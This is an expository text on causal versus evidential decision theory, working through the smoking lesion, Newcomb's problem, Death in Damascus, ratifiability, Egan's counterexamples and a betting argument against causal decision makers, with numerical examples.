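In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smoking didn't cause cancer, and that a gene caused both cancer and the desire to smoke. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works out what someone who believed this should do. Smoking adds 1 to her utility and cancer subtracts 10. She thinks the probability of cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't, because smoking is a sign of the gene. On the evidential rule,

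smoke: 1 − 10 × 0.8 = −7

don't smoke: −10 × 0.2 = −2

so she should give up smoking.

The causal rule needs the probability that she has the gene. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, considers the simple case in which the gene is certain to cause cancer and nothing else does. If she is as likely to smoke as not, her probability of having the gene is 0.5, the average of 0.8 and 0.2. She has the gene or lacks it whatever she does now, so the causal rule uses 0.5 for both options:

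smoke: 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −4

don't smoke: −10 × 0.5 = −5

Smoking is better by 1, whatever the probability of the gene. Pollock thinks this is clearly the right answer in the story. The textbook describes it as odd that the evidential calculation would be the same if smoking caused cancer. By not smoking, this person would avoid evidence that she has the gene, but she would not make cancer any less likely.

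### Four formulas

Jeffrey's formula, which we met earlier as the utility one expects given that one does A, is

V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) u(A & Sᵢ),

where P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described V as a measure of news value, meaning how welcome it would be to learn that one is going to do A.

The causal rule requires a different way of supposing the action. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the difference by supposing that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we learned that it did have them, we would still know that Hitler never used them, and would infer that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. If we instead ask what would have happened had Germany got them, we should expect that he would have used them. Conditional probability corresponds to learning that the supposition is true.

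In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional. Gibbard and Harper developed the idea in 1978. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents it, the formula is

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ Sᵢ) u(A & Sᵢ),

where A □→ S means "if A were done, S would be the case". On Stalnaker's account, this is true if S holds in the possible world that is most like ours among those where A is done. The conditional "if she stopped smoking, she would get cancer" is then true if she has the gene and false if she doesn't, so its probability is 0.5.

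As we saw with the boiler, these conditionals may lack a truth value when the outcome depends on chance, and then their probabilities needn't sum to 1. Brian Skyrms avoided the conditionals by separating what the agent can influence from what she can't. Let each Kᵢ be a full description of the factors outside her influence, and each Cⱼ a description of factors within it. Then

U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ & A) u(Cⱼ & Kᵢ & A).

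In the smoking story, K₁ is having the gene and K₂ is lacking it. Smoking is worth −9 with the gene and 1 without it, so its expected value is 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4, as before. Lewis's 1981 version averages over *dependency hypotheses*, each of which specifies how everything the agent cares about does and doesn't depend causally on what she does now. His formula, Σ P(Kᵢ) u(Kᵢ & A), equals Skyrms's if we compute u(Kᵢ & A) as Skyrms's inner sum. Pollock reaches a formula of the same form by a rule about time. Under this rule, each possible state of the world up to the moment of action keeps the probability it already had, and the action changes only the probabilities of what comes later.

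The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws the causes as arrows in a graph. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use his notation to set the two rules side by side. A hidden state s influences both the action a and the outcome e, and a also influences e, so

P(s, a, e) = P(s) P(a | s) P(e | s, a).

To *intervene* on the action, written do(a), is to set it from outside, so that the hidden state no longer influences it. We therefore delete the factor P(a | s) and leave the others alone. Forcing a barometer's needle down is an intervention of this kind, and it doesn't bring on a storm, although seeing the needle fall is good evidence that one is coming. The two probabilities of an outcome are then

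P(e | a) = Σ P(s | a) P(e | s, a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(s) P(e | s, a).

The evidential rule differs from the causal rule only in using P(s | a) instead of P(s). The rules agree if the action is no evidence about the hidden state, or if the hidden state makes no difference to the outcome once the action is fixed. The company that chose at random which boilers to service could estimate the effect of servicing from the breakdown rates, because servicing was no evidence about a boiler's condition.

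### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of disagreement, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that she would take that box alone. She knows all this, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

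| Option | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If we count dollars as utility, the evidential rule gives

opaque box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and recommends taking the opaque box alone, or *one-boxing*. The causal rule needs only her credence c that the million is there, which is the same for both options because her choice can't change what is in the box:

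opaque box: 1,000,000c

both boxes: 1,000,000c + 1,000

*Two-boxing* is worth $1,000 more whatever c is.

Describing the states badly can hide this. Suppose she uses "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as her states, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 whichever option she takes. She again gets 990,000 and 11,000, although she has used only unconditional probabilities. From the causal point of view, her mistake is to use states that she can affect. If the predictor expected her to take one box, taking one makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong. Lewis rules out such states by allowing only dependency hypotheses. Gibbard and Harper's formula handles them correctly, because "if I took one box, the prediction would be right" has the same probability as "the predictor expected me to take one box".

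The evidential rule recommends taking one box even when the predictor is much less than 99% accurate. With accuracy r, it does so when 1,000,000r exceeds 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000, that is, when r is above 0.5005. Everitt and colleagues argue that similar problems are therefore fairly common. Employers guess whether their staff are trustworthy, and parents guess what their children intend to do. An artificial agent may face a much better predictor that has read its source code.

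The two rules can disagree even when no one makes a prediction. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two prisoners must each confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 8 years. If both confess, each serves 5 years, and if neither does, each serves 1. Suppose one prisoner cares only about her own sentence. Confessing shortens it whatever her partner does, so the causal rule favors confessing. But suppose she is also 80% confident that her partner, who thinks much as she does, will make the same choice. On the evidential rule, she should then expect 0.8 × 5 = 4 years if she confesses and 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4 if she stays silent. Similarly, a voter may think that 1 or 2% of her candidate's supporters will use the same reasons she does to decide whether to vote. The causal rule counts only her own vote, which almost certainly won't decide the election,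 while the evidential rule also counts what her decision indicates about theirs.

### The case for taking both boxes

The opaque box is either full or empty, and the agent gets its contents whichever option she picks. She controls only whether she also gets the extra $1,000.

This is a dominance argument, and relying on dominance would be a mistake in the boiler owner's case. We saw that dominance is safe when the choice's effect on the probabilities can't outweigh the difference in payoffs, which is $1,000 here. On the causal reading, the choice doesn't change the probabilities, so dominance is safe. On the evidential reading, taking both boxes lowers the probability of the million from 0.99 to 0.01, which reduces the expected payoff by $980,000, far more than the $1,000 gained. The two sides can therefore agree on when dominance is safe and still disagree about Newcomb's problem.

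*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports the causal side with a story about a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which option would pay more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, so she can follow the advice without having the friend. We usually calculate expected utility because we don't know which option is best given the facts. In Newcomb's problem, the agent does know, but she would choose the other one if she followed the evidential rule.

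The evidential rule can also recommend paying to stay ignorant, as Skyrms noted. Suppose the predictor will reveal the contents before she chooses unless she pays $100,000. If she saw the contents, she would take both boxes, and the predictor would probably have foreseen that. If the predictor is still right 99% of the time, refusing to pay is worth $11,000 on the evidential rule, and paying is worth $990,000 − $100,000 = $890,000. The rule therefore favors paying, although seeing the contents would be free and wouldn't change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

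### The case for taking one box

If 100 people take one box, about 99 leave with $1,000,000, and the average is about $990,000. If 100 people take both, the average is about $11,000. The agent wants as much money as possible and can decide which group to join. A theory of rational choice is supposed to help people achieve their goals, so joining the poorer group seems a perverse recommendation.

Causal decision theorists reply that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but nobody should buy a business-class ticket to get rich. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a traveller already knows how much money she has, so buying an expensive ticket tells her nothing new about it. Newcomb's agent doesn't know what is in the box, and her choice is the best evidence she has.

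A better reply is that the two groups had different options. Nearly all the one-boxers faced a full box, so they took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000. Nearly all the two-boxers faced an empty one, so they took $1,000 when one-boxing would have got them nothing. On this view the predictor gives better opportunities to people who will choose irrationally, and their wealth is no sign that they chose well. A one-boxer can answer that it is strange to call a choice irrational when the agent can predict that it will be accompanied by a much better result by her own standards. The one-boxer's argument from average winnings compares people who faced different boxes, whereas the dominance argument compares what one person could get from the same boxes.

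Philosophers still disagree when the predictor is infallible. Some say that the agent is then really choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Howard Sobel and others reply that a one-boxer who is certain to get the million would still have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

A causal decision theorist can accept part of the argument from wealth. If someone hears about the game before the predictor studies her, becoming the sort of person who takes one box would cause the predictor to fill it, so the causal rule recommends becoming that sort of person if she can. Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, the rule recommends taking both, because it evaluates her choice given her current circumstances, even if they result from poor preparation. Someone who follows the rule at both times would therefore want, at the earlier time, to prevent her later self from following it.

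Philosophers haven't reached a consensus. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking only one.

### The tickle defence

Some defenders of the evidential rule say that, properly applied, it agrees with the causal rule. Their argument is easiest to follow in the smoking story, where the gene makes people smoke by giving them a desire to. Someone who feels the desire already has that evidence of the gene, and acting on it gives her no more. Suppose feeling the desire raises her probability of cancer to 0.8. It stays at 0.8 whether or not she smokes, so the evidential rule gives

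smoke: 1 − 10 × 0.8 = −7

don't smoke: −10 × 0.8 = −8

and she should smoke, as the causal rule says. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, because it relies on a noticeable "tickle" that contains all the evidence the action would otherwise provide. In technical terms, the tickle *screens off* the action from the gene.

Ellery Eells applied the idea to Newcomb's problem. If the agent's beliefs and desires led both to her choice and to the prediction, and she knows what they are, then her choice should give her no further evidence about the prediction. The probability that the box is full is then the same for both options, so she should take both boxes under the evidential rule too.

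The defence works only if she knows a great deal about herself. The evidential rule recommends one box whenever choosing it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001 compared with taking both, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 is $1,000. Self-knowledge must therefore remove almost all the evidence her choice provides. Lewis and Pollock objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose on the basis of them. Paul Horwich added that even someone who knows them may not know how they produce her choice. Eells responded with a version in which the agent keeps learning about herself as she deliberates, but Sobel argued that this doesn't make the rules agree in every case. Simon Huttegger, who developed this approach further in 2023, notes that the rules can still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does.

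The defence therefore removes many of the everyday cases in which the evidential rule seems to give bad advice, but not Newcomb's problem. This may be why ordinary examples don't decide the dispute. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that our intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle it. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, takes Newcomb's problem to favour the causal rule and some unusual examples by Arif Ahmed to favour the evidential one. He proposes a third theory, which evaluates an option by what would probably follow in possible worlds that match the actual one in every fact that the decision doesn't causally affect.

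### Whether the axioms choose a reading

Sunehag and Hutter derive a probability distribution for each action from conditions on a person's choices, and write the two distributions as Pr(· | a₁) and Pr(· | a₂). The bar suggests conditional probability, but the proof doesn't depend on that notation, so we should check whether the conditions support either reading.

The outcomes are "opaque box full" and "opaque box empty", and an observer can change what each option pays in each outcome. An evidential decision maker uses the probabilities (0.99, 0.01) when she considers taking one box and (0.01, 0.99) when she considers taking both. A causal decision maker uses the same pair for both options, say (0.6, 0.4). Each can compare any two options and chooses the one with the higher expected value by her own probabilities, so both meet the conditions of completeness, symmetry, combination and sure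 gains. The observer can tell them apart by adding money to the transparent box. The causal decision maker takes both boxes if the transparent one contains any money, while the evidential decision maker does so only if it contains more than $980,000. The theorem recovers the probabilities each decision maker uses and doesn't rule out either set.

Sunehag and Hutter's explanation of the construction leans towards the causal reading. They intend the construction for choices that may affect the outcome, and describe the two environments as those "that result from the two different actions". The contents of the opaque box don't result from the agent's choice, so by this description the box is a passive environment and the conditions for passive environments apply. Subtracting the payoffs of taking one box from those of taking both leaves (1,000, 1,000), a sure gain, so the agent must take both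 boxes.

Their bets on pairs of outcomes also suggest the causal reading, if we take a pair to describe what the box would contain under each choice. Someone who knows that the contents are already fixed gives probability only to "full either way" and "empty either way", so the million is equally probable under both options. For the million to have probability 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both, she would have to give a probability of at least 0.98 to "full if I take one box, empty if I take both", which nobody who understands the problem believes.

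An evidential decision theorist doesn't have to accept this interpretation. She can treat the two environments as two pieces of news about the same world, and say that the conditions for passive environments apply only when the action gives no evidence about the outcome. We saw earlier that the conditions can be stated without mentioning pairs, and that her choices don't determine the probabilities of the pairs. So the disagreement is about whether Newcomb's box counts as passive, which someone has to decide before applying the axioms.

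Everitt and colleagues explain why this question rarely comes up in work on artificial agents. Most of that work assumes that the environment has no information about the agent except her actions, as when a program plays chess. It is then usually clear what the probabilities under each action should be. If the environment contains the agent, or a predictor who has studied her, someone must specify whether Savage's formula uses P(· | a) or P(· | do(a)). More general axioms don't remove this need. Jeffrey proved a representation theorem for evidential decision theory, and Brad Armendt proved one for causal decision theory. Joyce's 1999 theorem covers both, depending on how one interprets its probabilities.

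The evidential reading also requires the agent to have a credence that she will do A, because P(S | A) is P(S & A) / P(A), and the choices don't supply that credence. The usual way to measure it would be to offer her a bet on A, but the bet would give her a reason to do A, which is another case of moral hazard. Isaac Levi thought that someone who is deliberating can't have such credences. Joyce replied that a deliberating agent can have them, even if bets don't measure them, and that the causal rule doesn't need them.

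Two people can use the same action-dependent probabilities while disagreeing about what causes what. Ruth knows that nothing can change the contents of the box now, and follows the evidential rule. Carla follows the causal rule but believes that the predictor secretly fills or empties the box after seeing her choice, and makes a mistake 1% of the time. Both act on 0.99 and 0.01, so they make the same choices however an observer changes the payoffs. But if the observer offers to let a machine choose for them, and the predictor couldn't have foreseen the machine's choice, Carla still wants it to take one box, while Ruth wants it to take both because its choice is no evidence about what the predictor put in the box.

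### Causal beliefs from preferences over interventions

The machine sets the action from outside, so it carries out an intervention. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, show how to recover a person's whole picture of causes and effects from her preferences between interventions. They describe the world with two kinds of variables. *Exogenous* variables, such as whether she has the gene, depend on factors outside the model. Each *endogenous* variable, such as whether she smokes or whether she gets cancer, has an equation that gives its value from the other variables. The simplest actions set one or more endogenous variables to chosen values. She can also make an action conditional on a test, as in "if she has the gene, stop her smoking; otherwise, do nothing".

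The central idea is that forcing something to happen makes no difference if it would have happened anyway. Take a smoker with the gene and cancer, and compare two interventions:

1. Make her a non-smoker.
2. Make her a non-smoker and also make her have cancer.

Someone who thinks the gene causes the cancer expects the same result from both interventions, so she is indifferent between them. Someone who thinks smoking causes it expects the first intervention to prevent the smoker's cancer, so she strictly prefers that one. Halpern and Piermont use this kind of indifference to define what the person thinks an intervention would lead to.

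They then place five conditions on her preferences:

- *Cancellation*: suppose two lists of actions contain the same interventions in every situation, in a different order. If she likes each action in the first list at least as much as its counterpart in the second, except perhaps the last, then she likes the last action in the second list at least as much as the last in the first.
- *Model uniqueness*: for each setting of the exogenous variables, she regards at most one complete description of the world as possible before anyone intervenes.
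- *Definiteness*: for every intervention and every other endogenous variable, there is some value that she thinks the variable would take.
- *Centeredness*: setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
- *Recursivity*: her causal relations contain no loops.

Preferences meet these conditions exactly when she ranks actions by

Σ P(k) u(A, k),

where k ranges over the settings of the exogenous variables and u(A, k) is the utility of the world that her equations predict if she does A in setting k. All her uncertainty is about k, since she has no doubts about the equations. (If she isn't sure whether smoking is harmful, the model can include that as another exogenous variable.)

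Her preferences may fit more than one set of equations. If she doesn't care whether a smoker's fingers are yellow, she is indifferent between forcing them to be yellow and forcing them to be clean, so the observer can't tell from her preferences whether she thinks smoking stains them. Halpern and Piermont prove that the observer can identify her causal model if and only if a stronger form of definiteness holds, under which only one value of each variable passes the indifference test.

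The method requires preferences about interventions that nobody can carry out, such as giving someone cancer without changing anything that leads to it. This is another form of the problem of Savage's absurd acts. The method also covers only single decisions, and Halpern and Piermont leave sequences of interventions to later work.

The theorem separates Ruth from Carla, but it doesn't show that Ruth should take both boxes. Its objects of choice are interventions by assumption, and Ruth can have ordinary preferences between interventions. But she denies that her own free choice is an intervention, because the predictor could foresee it. An argument against her would have to show that an agent should treat her own choice as she would treat the machine's.

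Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, make this an explicit assumption. They consider a decision maker who doesn't know which causal graph is correct, and add to Savage's axioms the statement that choosing an action means intervening on a variable of the true graph. They note that they are staying out of the dispute between the evidential and causal theories. Their result is that she acts as if she had a probability P(g) for each possible graph g, and ranks actions by

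Σ u(c) Σ P(g) P_g(c | do(a)),

where the outer sum is over consequences c, the inner one is over graphs, and P_g is the probability according to graph g.

We can try this on a smoker who isn't sure whether to believe the tobacco companies. She gives a probability of 0.9 to the graph in which the gene causes cancer and 0.1 to the one in which smoking does. Both graphs fit the same statistics, in which 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer. But they disagree about interventions:

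| | Cancer if she smokes | Cancer if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The gene causes cancer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smoking causes cancer | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average, weighted 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

With the earlier utilities, smoking is worth 1 − 5.3 = −4.3 and not smoking is worth −4.7, so she should smoke. If her credence that smoking causes cancer were above 1/6, she should not smoke, because smoking would then raise her chance of cancer by more than 0.1. The evidential rule, applied to the statistics alone, values smoking at −7 and not smoking at −2, regardless of her credences about the graphs.

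Someone who was certain that smoking is slightly harmful could use the same averages and would make the same choices. An observer could distinguish this person from the uncertain smoker by what each would pay for a study that reveals the correct graph, as with the boiler inspection. The uncertain smoker would carry on if the study showed that the gene was responsible and stop if it showed that smoking was, for an expected utility of 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−2) = −3.8. The study is therefore worth 0.5 to her, and nothing to someone who is certain of the graph.

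## Odds that depend on a prediction of the choice

In Newcomb's problem, under the causal rule, the agent should take both boxes whatever her credence that the opaque one is full. In other problems with a predictor, which option is better depends on her credence about the prediction, and that credence changes as she makes up her mind. Whenever she settles on one option, the other starts to look better.

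### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced the standard example in 1978. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or go to Aleppo, and she will die if Death is waiting in the city she chooses. Death has already chosen his city by predicting hers, and his predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever city people go to. Let survival be worth 1 to her and death 0.

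Let x be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Death is in Aleppo if she goes there and he predicted correctly, or if she stays and he predicted wrongly. The probability that he is there is therefore

0.99x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.01 + 0.98x.

Nothing she does now will move Death, so the causal rule uses this probability for both options:

Aleppo: 1 − (0.01 + 0.98x) = 0.99 − 0.98x

Damascus: 0.01 + 0.98x

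If she is 90% confident that she will go to Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 0.108 and Damascus 0.892, so she should stay. But once she is 90% confident that she will stay, the two values swap and she should go. Philosophers call this reversal *decision instability*. The cities are equal, at 0.5 each, only when she is 50% confident that she will go (x = 1/2).

The evidential rule assigns each city a value of 0.01 whatever x is, because it uses the probability that she survives given that she goes there. This matches the survival rate among travellers, 99% of whom die.

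The balance point needn't be at one half. If the unpleasantness of the journey to Aleppo subtracts 0.1 from the value of going, the two values are equal when 0.89 − 0.98x = 0.01 + 0.98x, which gives x ≈ 0.45. Under the evidential rule, she should then stay in Damascus, because her chance of survival is the same whichever city she chooses and staying spares her the journey.

### Ratifiable choices

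Jeffrey proposed a test for such cases in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. The agent supposes that she has finally decided on option A and adopts the credences she would then have. She uses those credences to evaluate all her options, including the ones she has decided against. If none of them is better than A, then A is *ratifiable*. Allahverdyan, Galstyan and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization*, write the test as an inequality between costs. In terms of utility, we can define

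U(B | A) = Σ P(S | A) u(S & B),

which is the value of doing B by the lights of someone who has decided on A. Option A is ratifiable if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every option B. The evidential rule compares U(A | A) with U(B | B) instead.

In Newcomb's problem, someone who has decided to take both boxes thinks the opaque box has a 0.01 chance of being full. Taking both is then worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $10,000, so her decision is ratifiable. Someone who has decided to take one box thinks the chance is 0.99. Taking one is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so her decision isn't ratifiable. The test therefore recommends taking both boxes, although it uses evidential probabilities.

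In Damascus, the test rejects both options. If the traveller has decided to go to Aleppo, she values Aleppo at 0.01 and Damascus at 0.99, and these values are reversed if she has decided to stay.

Allahverdyan and colleagues object that the test assumes an unusual environment, one that responds to the agent's commitment to A even though she remains free to do B. The objection is fair in the case of Death, who predicts where she will be and not merely what she intends. If she decided on Aleppo and then went back to Damascus, he would probably have foreseen that too.

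### Deliberation in small steps

Skyrms treats deliberation as a process that takes time. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* traces his approach to a 1982 paper, in which a "mean demon" plays the same role as Death. The agent calculates the causal value of each option using her current credences, shifts them somewhat towards the better option, and calculates again.

One rule for the size of the shift comes from game theory. Let W be the average of the two values, weighted by her credences in going to each city. If Damascus is worth more than W by an amount d, her new credence in going to Aleppo is x / (1 + d). (When Aleppo is the better option, she applies the same rule to her credence in staying.)

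Suppose she starts at x = 0.8. Aleppo is worth 0.206 and Damascus 0.794, so W = 0.8 × 0.206 + 0.2 × 0.794 ≈ 0.324 and d ≈ 0.470. Her new credence is 0.8 / 1.470 ≈ 0.544. Repeating this gives:

| Step | Credence in going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.206 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.544 | 0.457 | 0.543 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.481 | 0.519 |
| 3 | 0.509 | 0.491 | 0.509 |
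| 4 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

After the first step, each step roughly halves her distance from one half. In Newcomb's problem, the same process leads her to take both boxes wherever she starts, because that option is always better.

The case for continuing past the first row is that her leaning is evidence about where Death is. She already has this evidence, so a calculation that leaves it out uses out-of-date probabilities.

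### Where deliberation should end

At one half, the traveller has no reason to lean further either way, but she has to be in one of the two cities tomorrow. Schwarz describes one natural response, that she ought to be in a state of indecision. Decision theory would then mainly recommend states of decision or indecision instead of acts.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. In the preprint, he argues that standard evidential decision theory violates a version of this maxim but standard causal decision theory doesn't. In the published version, he finds both theories unsatisfactory and proposes a new one that yields standard game theory under certain conditions. According to Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Arntzenius and the philosopher Wallace both hold that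 deliberation ends in a *mixed decision*, which here gives equal weight to the two cities.

Plommer objects that in many of these cases the proposal relies on miscalculating expected utilities. In the traveller's case, the correct value depends on what a mixed decision is. If it means tossing a coin that Death can't predict, she survives half the time, so the value is 0.5. But if it is only a state of mind that somehow ends with her in Aleppo, and Death foresaw this, her chance of surviving is 0.01. Averaging the values of the two cities gives 0.5 in both cases, which is wrong in the second.

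Plommer tentatively defends Joyce's alternative. Joyce also has the agent deliberate until she reaches the balance point, but he treats that point as a state of belief, not a decision to randomise. The two cities are then equally good by her credences, so she may pick either.

Ahmed described a case in 2014 that is a problem for this view. Suppose the traveller can pay a small fee to let a coin choose her city, and Death can't predict the coin. If q is her probability that Death is in Aleppo, going to Aleppo is worth 1 − q and going to the other city is worth q, so at least one of them is worth 0.5 or more. The coin is worth 0.5 minus the fee. So under the causal rule, she should not pay, whatever her credences are and however long she deliberates. Yet half the people who pay survive, compared with 1% of those who refuse.

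In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares use a counterexample from Ahmed to argue that the causal theory's dependency hypotheses leave too much out. They propose *functional decision theory*, in which an agent considers what would follow if her way of making decisions led to a different choice. A predictor who had modelled it would then have made a different prediction too.

### Egan's counterexamples

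Andy Egan published the best-known objections of this kind in 2007. In one, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live with psychopaths than die.

Let a world without psychopaths be worth 10 to Paul if he survives, his death −90, and not pressing 0. Suppose 95% of people who would press are psychopaths, and 5% of those who wouldn't. If x is his credence that he will press, his probability of being a psychopath is s = 0.05 + 0.9x, and the causal value of pressing is

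10(1 − s) − 90s = 10 − 100s.

If Paul begins with x = 0.01, then s = 0.059 and pressing is worth 4.1, so under the causal rule he should press. Egan finds this plainly irrational, because pressing would show that Paul is almost certainly about to die. Once Paul has decided to press, his own estimate of the value of pressing falls to −85.

In another of Egan's cases, which Joyce discusses, an assassin is deciding whether to shoot King Alfred. Killing him would make things better, but shooting takes nerve and a steady hand. The brain lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot also makes them miss, and missing would be worse than not shooting.

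Defenders of the causal rule reply that Paul shouldn't act on his first calculation, because it assumes he is unlikely to press and so can't support a firm decision to press. As he leans towards pressing, s rises, and pressing stops being better than refraining at s = 0.1, where x = 1/18, or about 0.056. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* uses Death in Damascus to illustrate how deliberation changes the calculation, then defends the theory against the assassin case with what it calls the Simple Response. Schwarz adds that Paul can't settle on refraining either, because he would then be confident that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing would look better again.

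This reply removes the recommendation to press, but it doesn't give Egan the verdict he wanted. At the balance point, pressing and refraining are equally good by Paul's credences, so Joyce's view permits either. Anyone who thinks pressing is irrational will still find the theory too permissive.

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, thinks that Egan's cases add nothing to the argument against the causal theory, because if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute it, neither do Egan's. He has a point, since Paul's reason for not pressing is that pressing would be very bad news about himself, and causal decision theorists have already rejected reasons of that kind in Newcomb's problem. But they can find Egan's cases persuasive without giving up two-boxing, because taking both boxes is better whatever the facts are, whereas whether pressing is better depends on the facts.

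*Egan and Agents* accepts that both theories have counterexamples and revises the evidential one. The agent first tests whether the evidential rule would mislead her. If it would, as in Newcomb's problem, she replaces her conditional credences with fictitious ones that are equal for all her options. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000.

### Credences about one's own choice

All these calculations gave the agent a credence x in her own act. Wolfgang Spohn agrees with Levi that an agent can't have such a credence while deliberating, partly because of the trouble with bets mentioned earlier.

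Suppose a hiker at a junction prefers the left path to the right by an amount worth $2. She would pay up to $8 for a ticket that pays $10 if she turns right, because she could then turn right and collect. She would pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1, because the prize wouldn't make up for the worse path. Her price per dollar of prize is 80 cents for the first ticket and zero for the second, and neither price depends on how likely she thought she was beforehand to turn right.

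Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek agree with Joyce that the problem lies in the bets, not the credences. A friend who knows the hiker well might be 90% confident that she will turn left, and the hiker can have the same evidence about herself. Being predictable doesn't mean she has no choice. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) contrasts a hiker at a junction with someone falling out of a helicopter. The hiker's path, unlike the falling person's, depends on her beliefs and desires, which is all the control that decision theory requires. He notes that people who apply decision theory to artificial agents assume that the agents' actions are predictable from their design and inputs.

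Levi and Spohn also hold that such credences are useless, because the agent needs to know how good her options are, not how likely she is to take them. This is usually true, but Damascus is an exception. Let x be the traveller's credence that she will go to Aleppo. If she thinks Death has a 0.3 probability of being there, and accepts that he predicts her choice correctly 99% of the time, then 0.01 + 0.98x = 0.3, so she is committed to x ≈ 0.296. To have no credence in her own choice, she would have to give up either her estimate of where Death is or her belief in his accuracy. But the causal rule needs that estimate to rank the cities, and the puzzle arises only if she believes he is accurate.

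### Selling boxes to a causal decision maker

The traveller is unlucky to meet Death, and a causal decision theorist can say that all her options were bad. By contrast, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that the agent could decline.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. The buyer cares only about money and has no way of choosing at random that she can't foresee.

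The box he buys contains $3 only if her prediction was wrong. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar and loses 25 cents, so under the evidential rule he should not buy.

Now let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that she predicted he would buy box 1, box 2 or nothing. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted he would buy it, so its probability of containing money is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 the probability is p₀ + p₁. Together these come to

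2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀ ≥ 1,

so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The causal value of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and the causal rule tells him to buy. For example, if p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.4 and p₀ = 0.1, box 1 seems to be worth a gain of 50 cents and box 2 a gain of 80 cents. As soon as he has paid for box 2, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

Deliberating longer doesn't help him. At the balance point between the boxes, he still gives each box at least an even chance of containing money, so buying looks better to him than walking away.

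An average loss may not persuade a causal decision theorist, since the two sides disagree about which expectations should guide a choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to decline on Tuesday. He knows he will buy a box, and on Monday he expects, as an outsider would, that the purchase will lose him 25 cents on average. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

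This is a Dutch book spread over two days. Some philosophers say a proper Dutch book requires the bookmaker to know no more than the victim. Oesterheld and Conitzer meet this condition by having someone else predict the choice and fill the boxes, and the seller sells them without looking inside. An earlier post, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, reached a related conclusion about causal agents whose expectations differ from the evidential ones. Its author has since replaced it with a better version.

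### Replies to the betting argument

The seller needs only a slight advantage over chance, so she can profit even from a causal decision theorist who doubts that anyone can predict him well. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can profit by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). With 55% accuracy she could use $2.10. The buyer would then expect to gain at least 5 cents but would lose 5.5 cents on average. Most people are this predictable even when it costs them money. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

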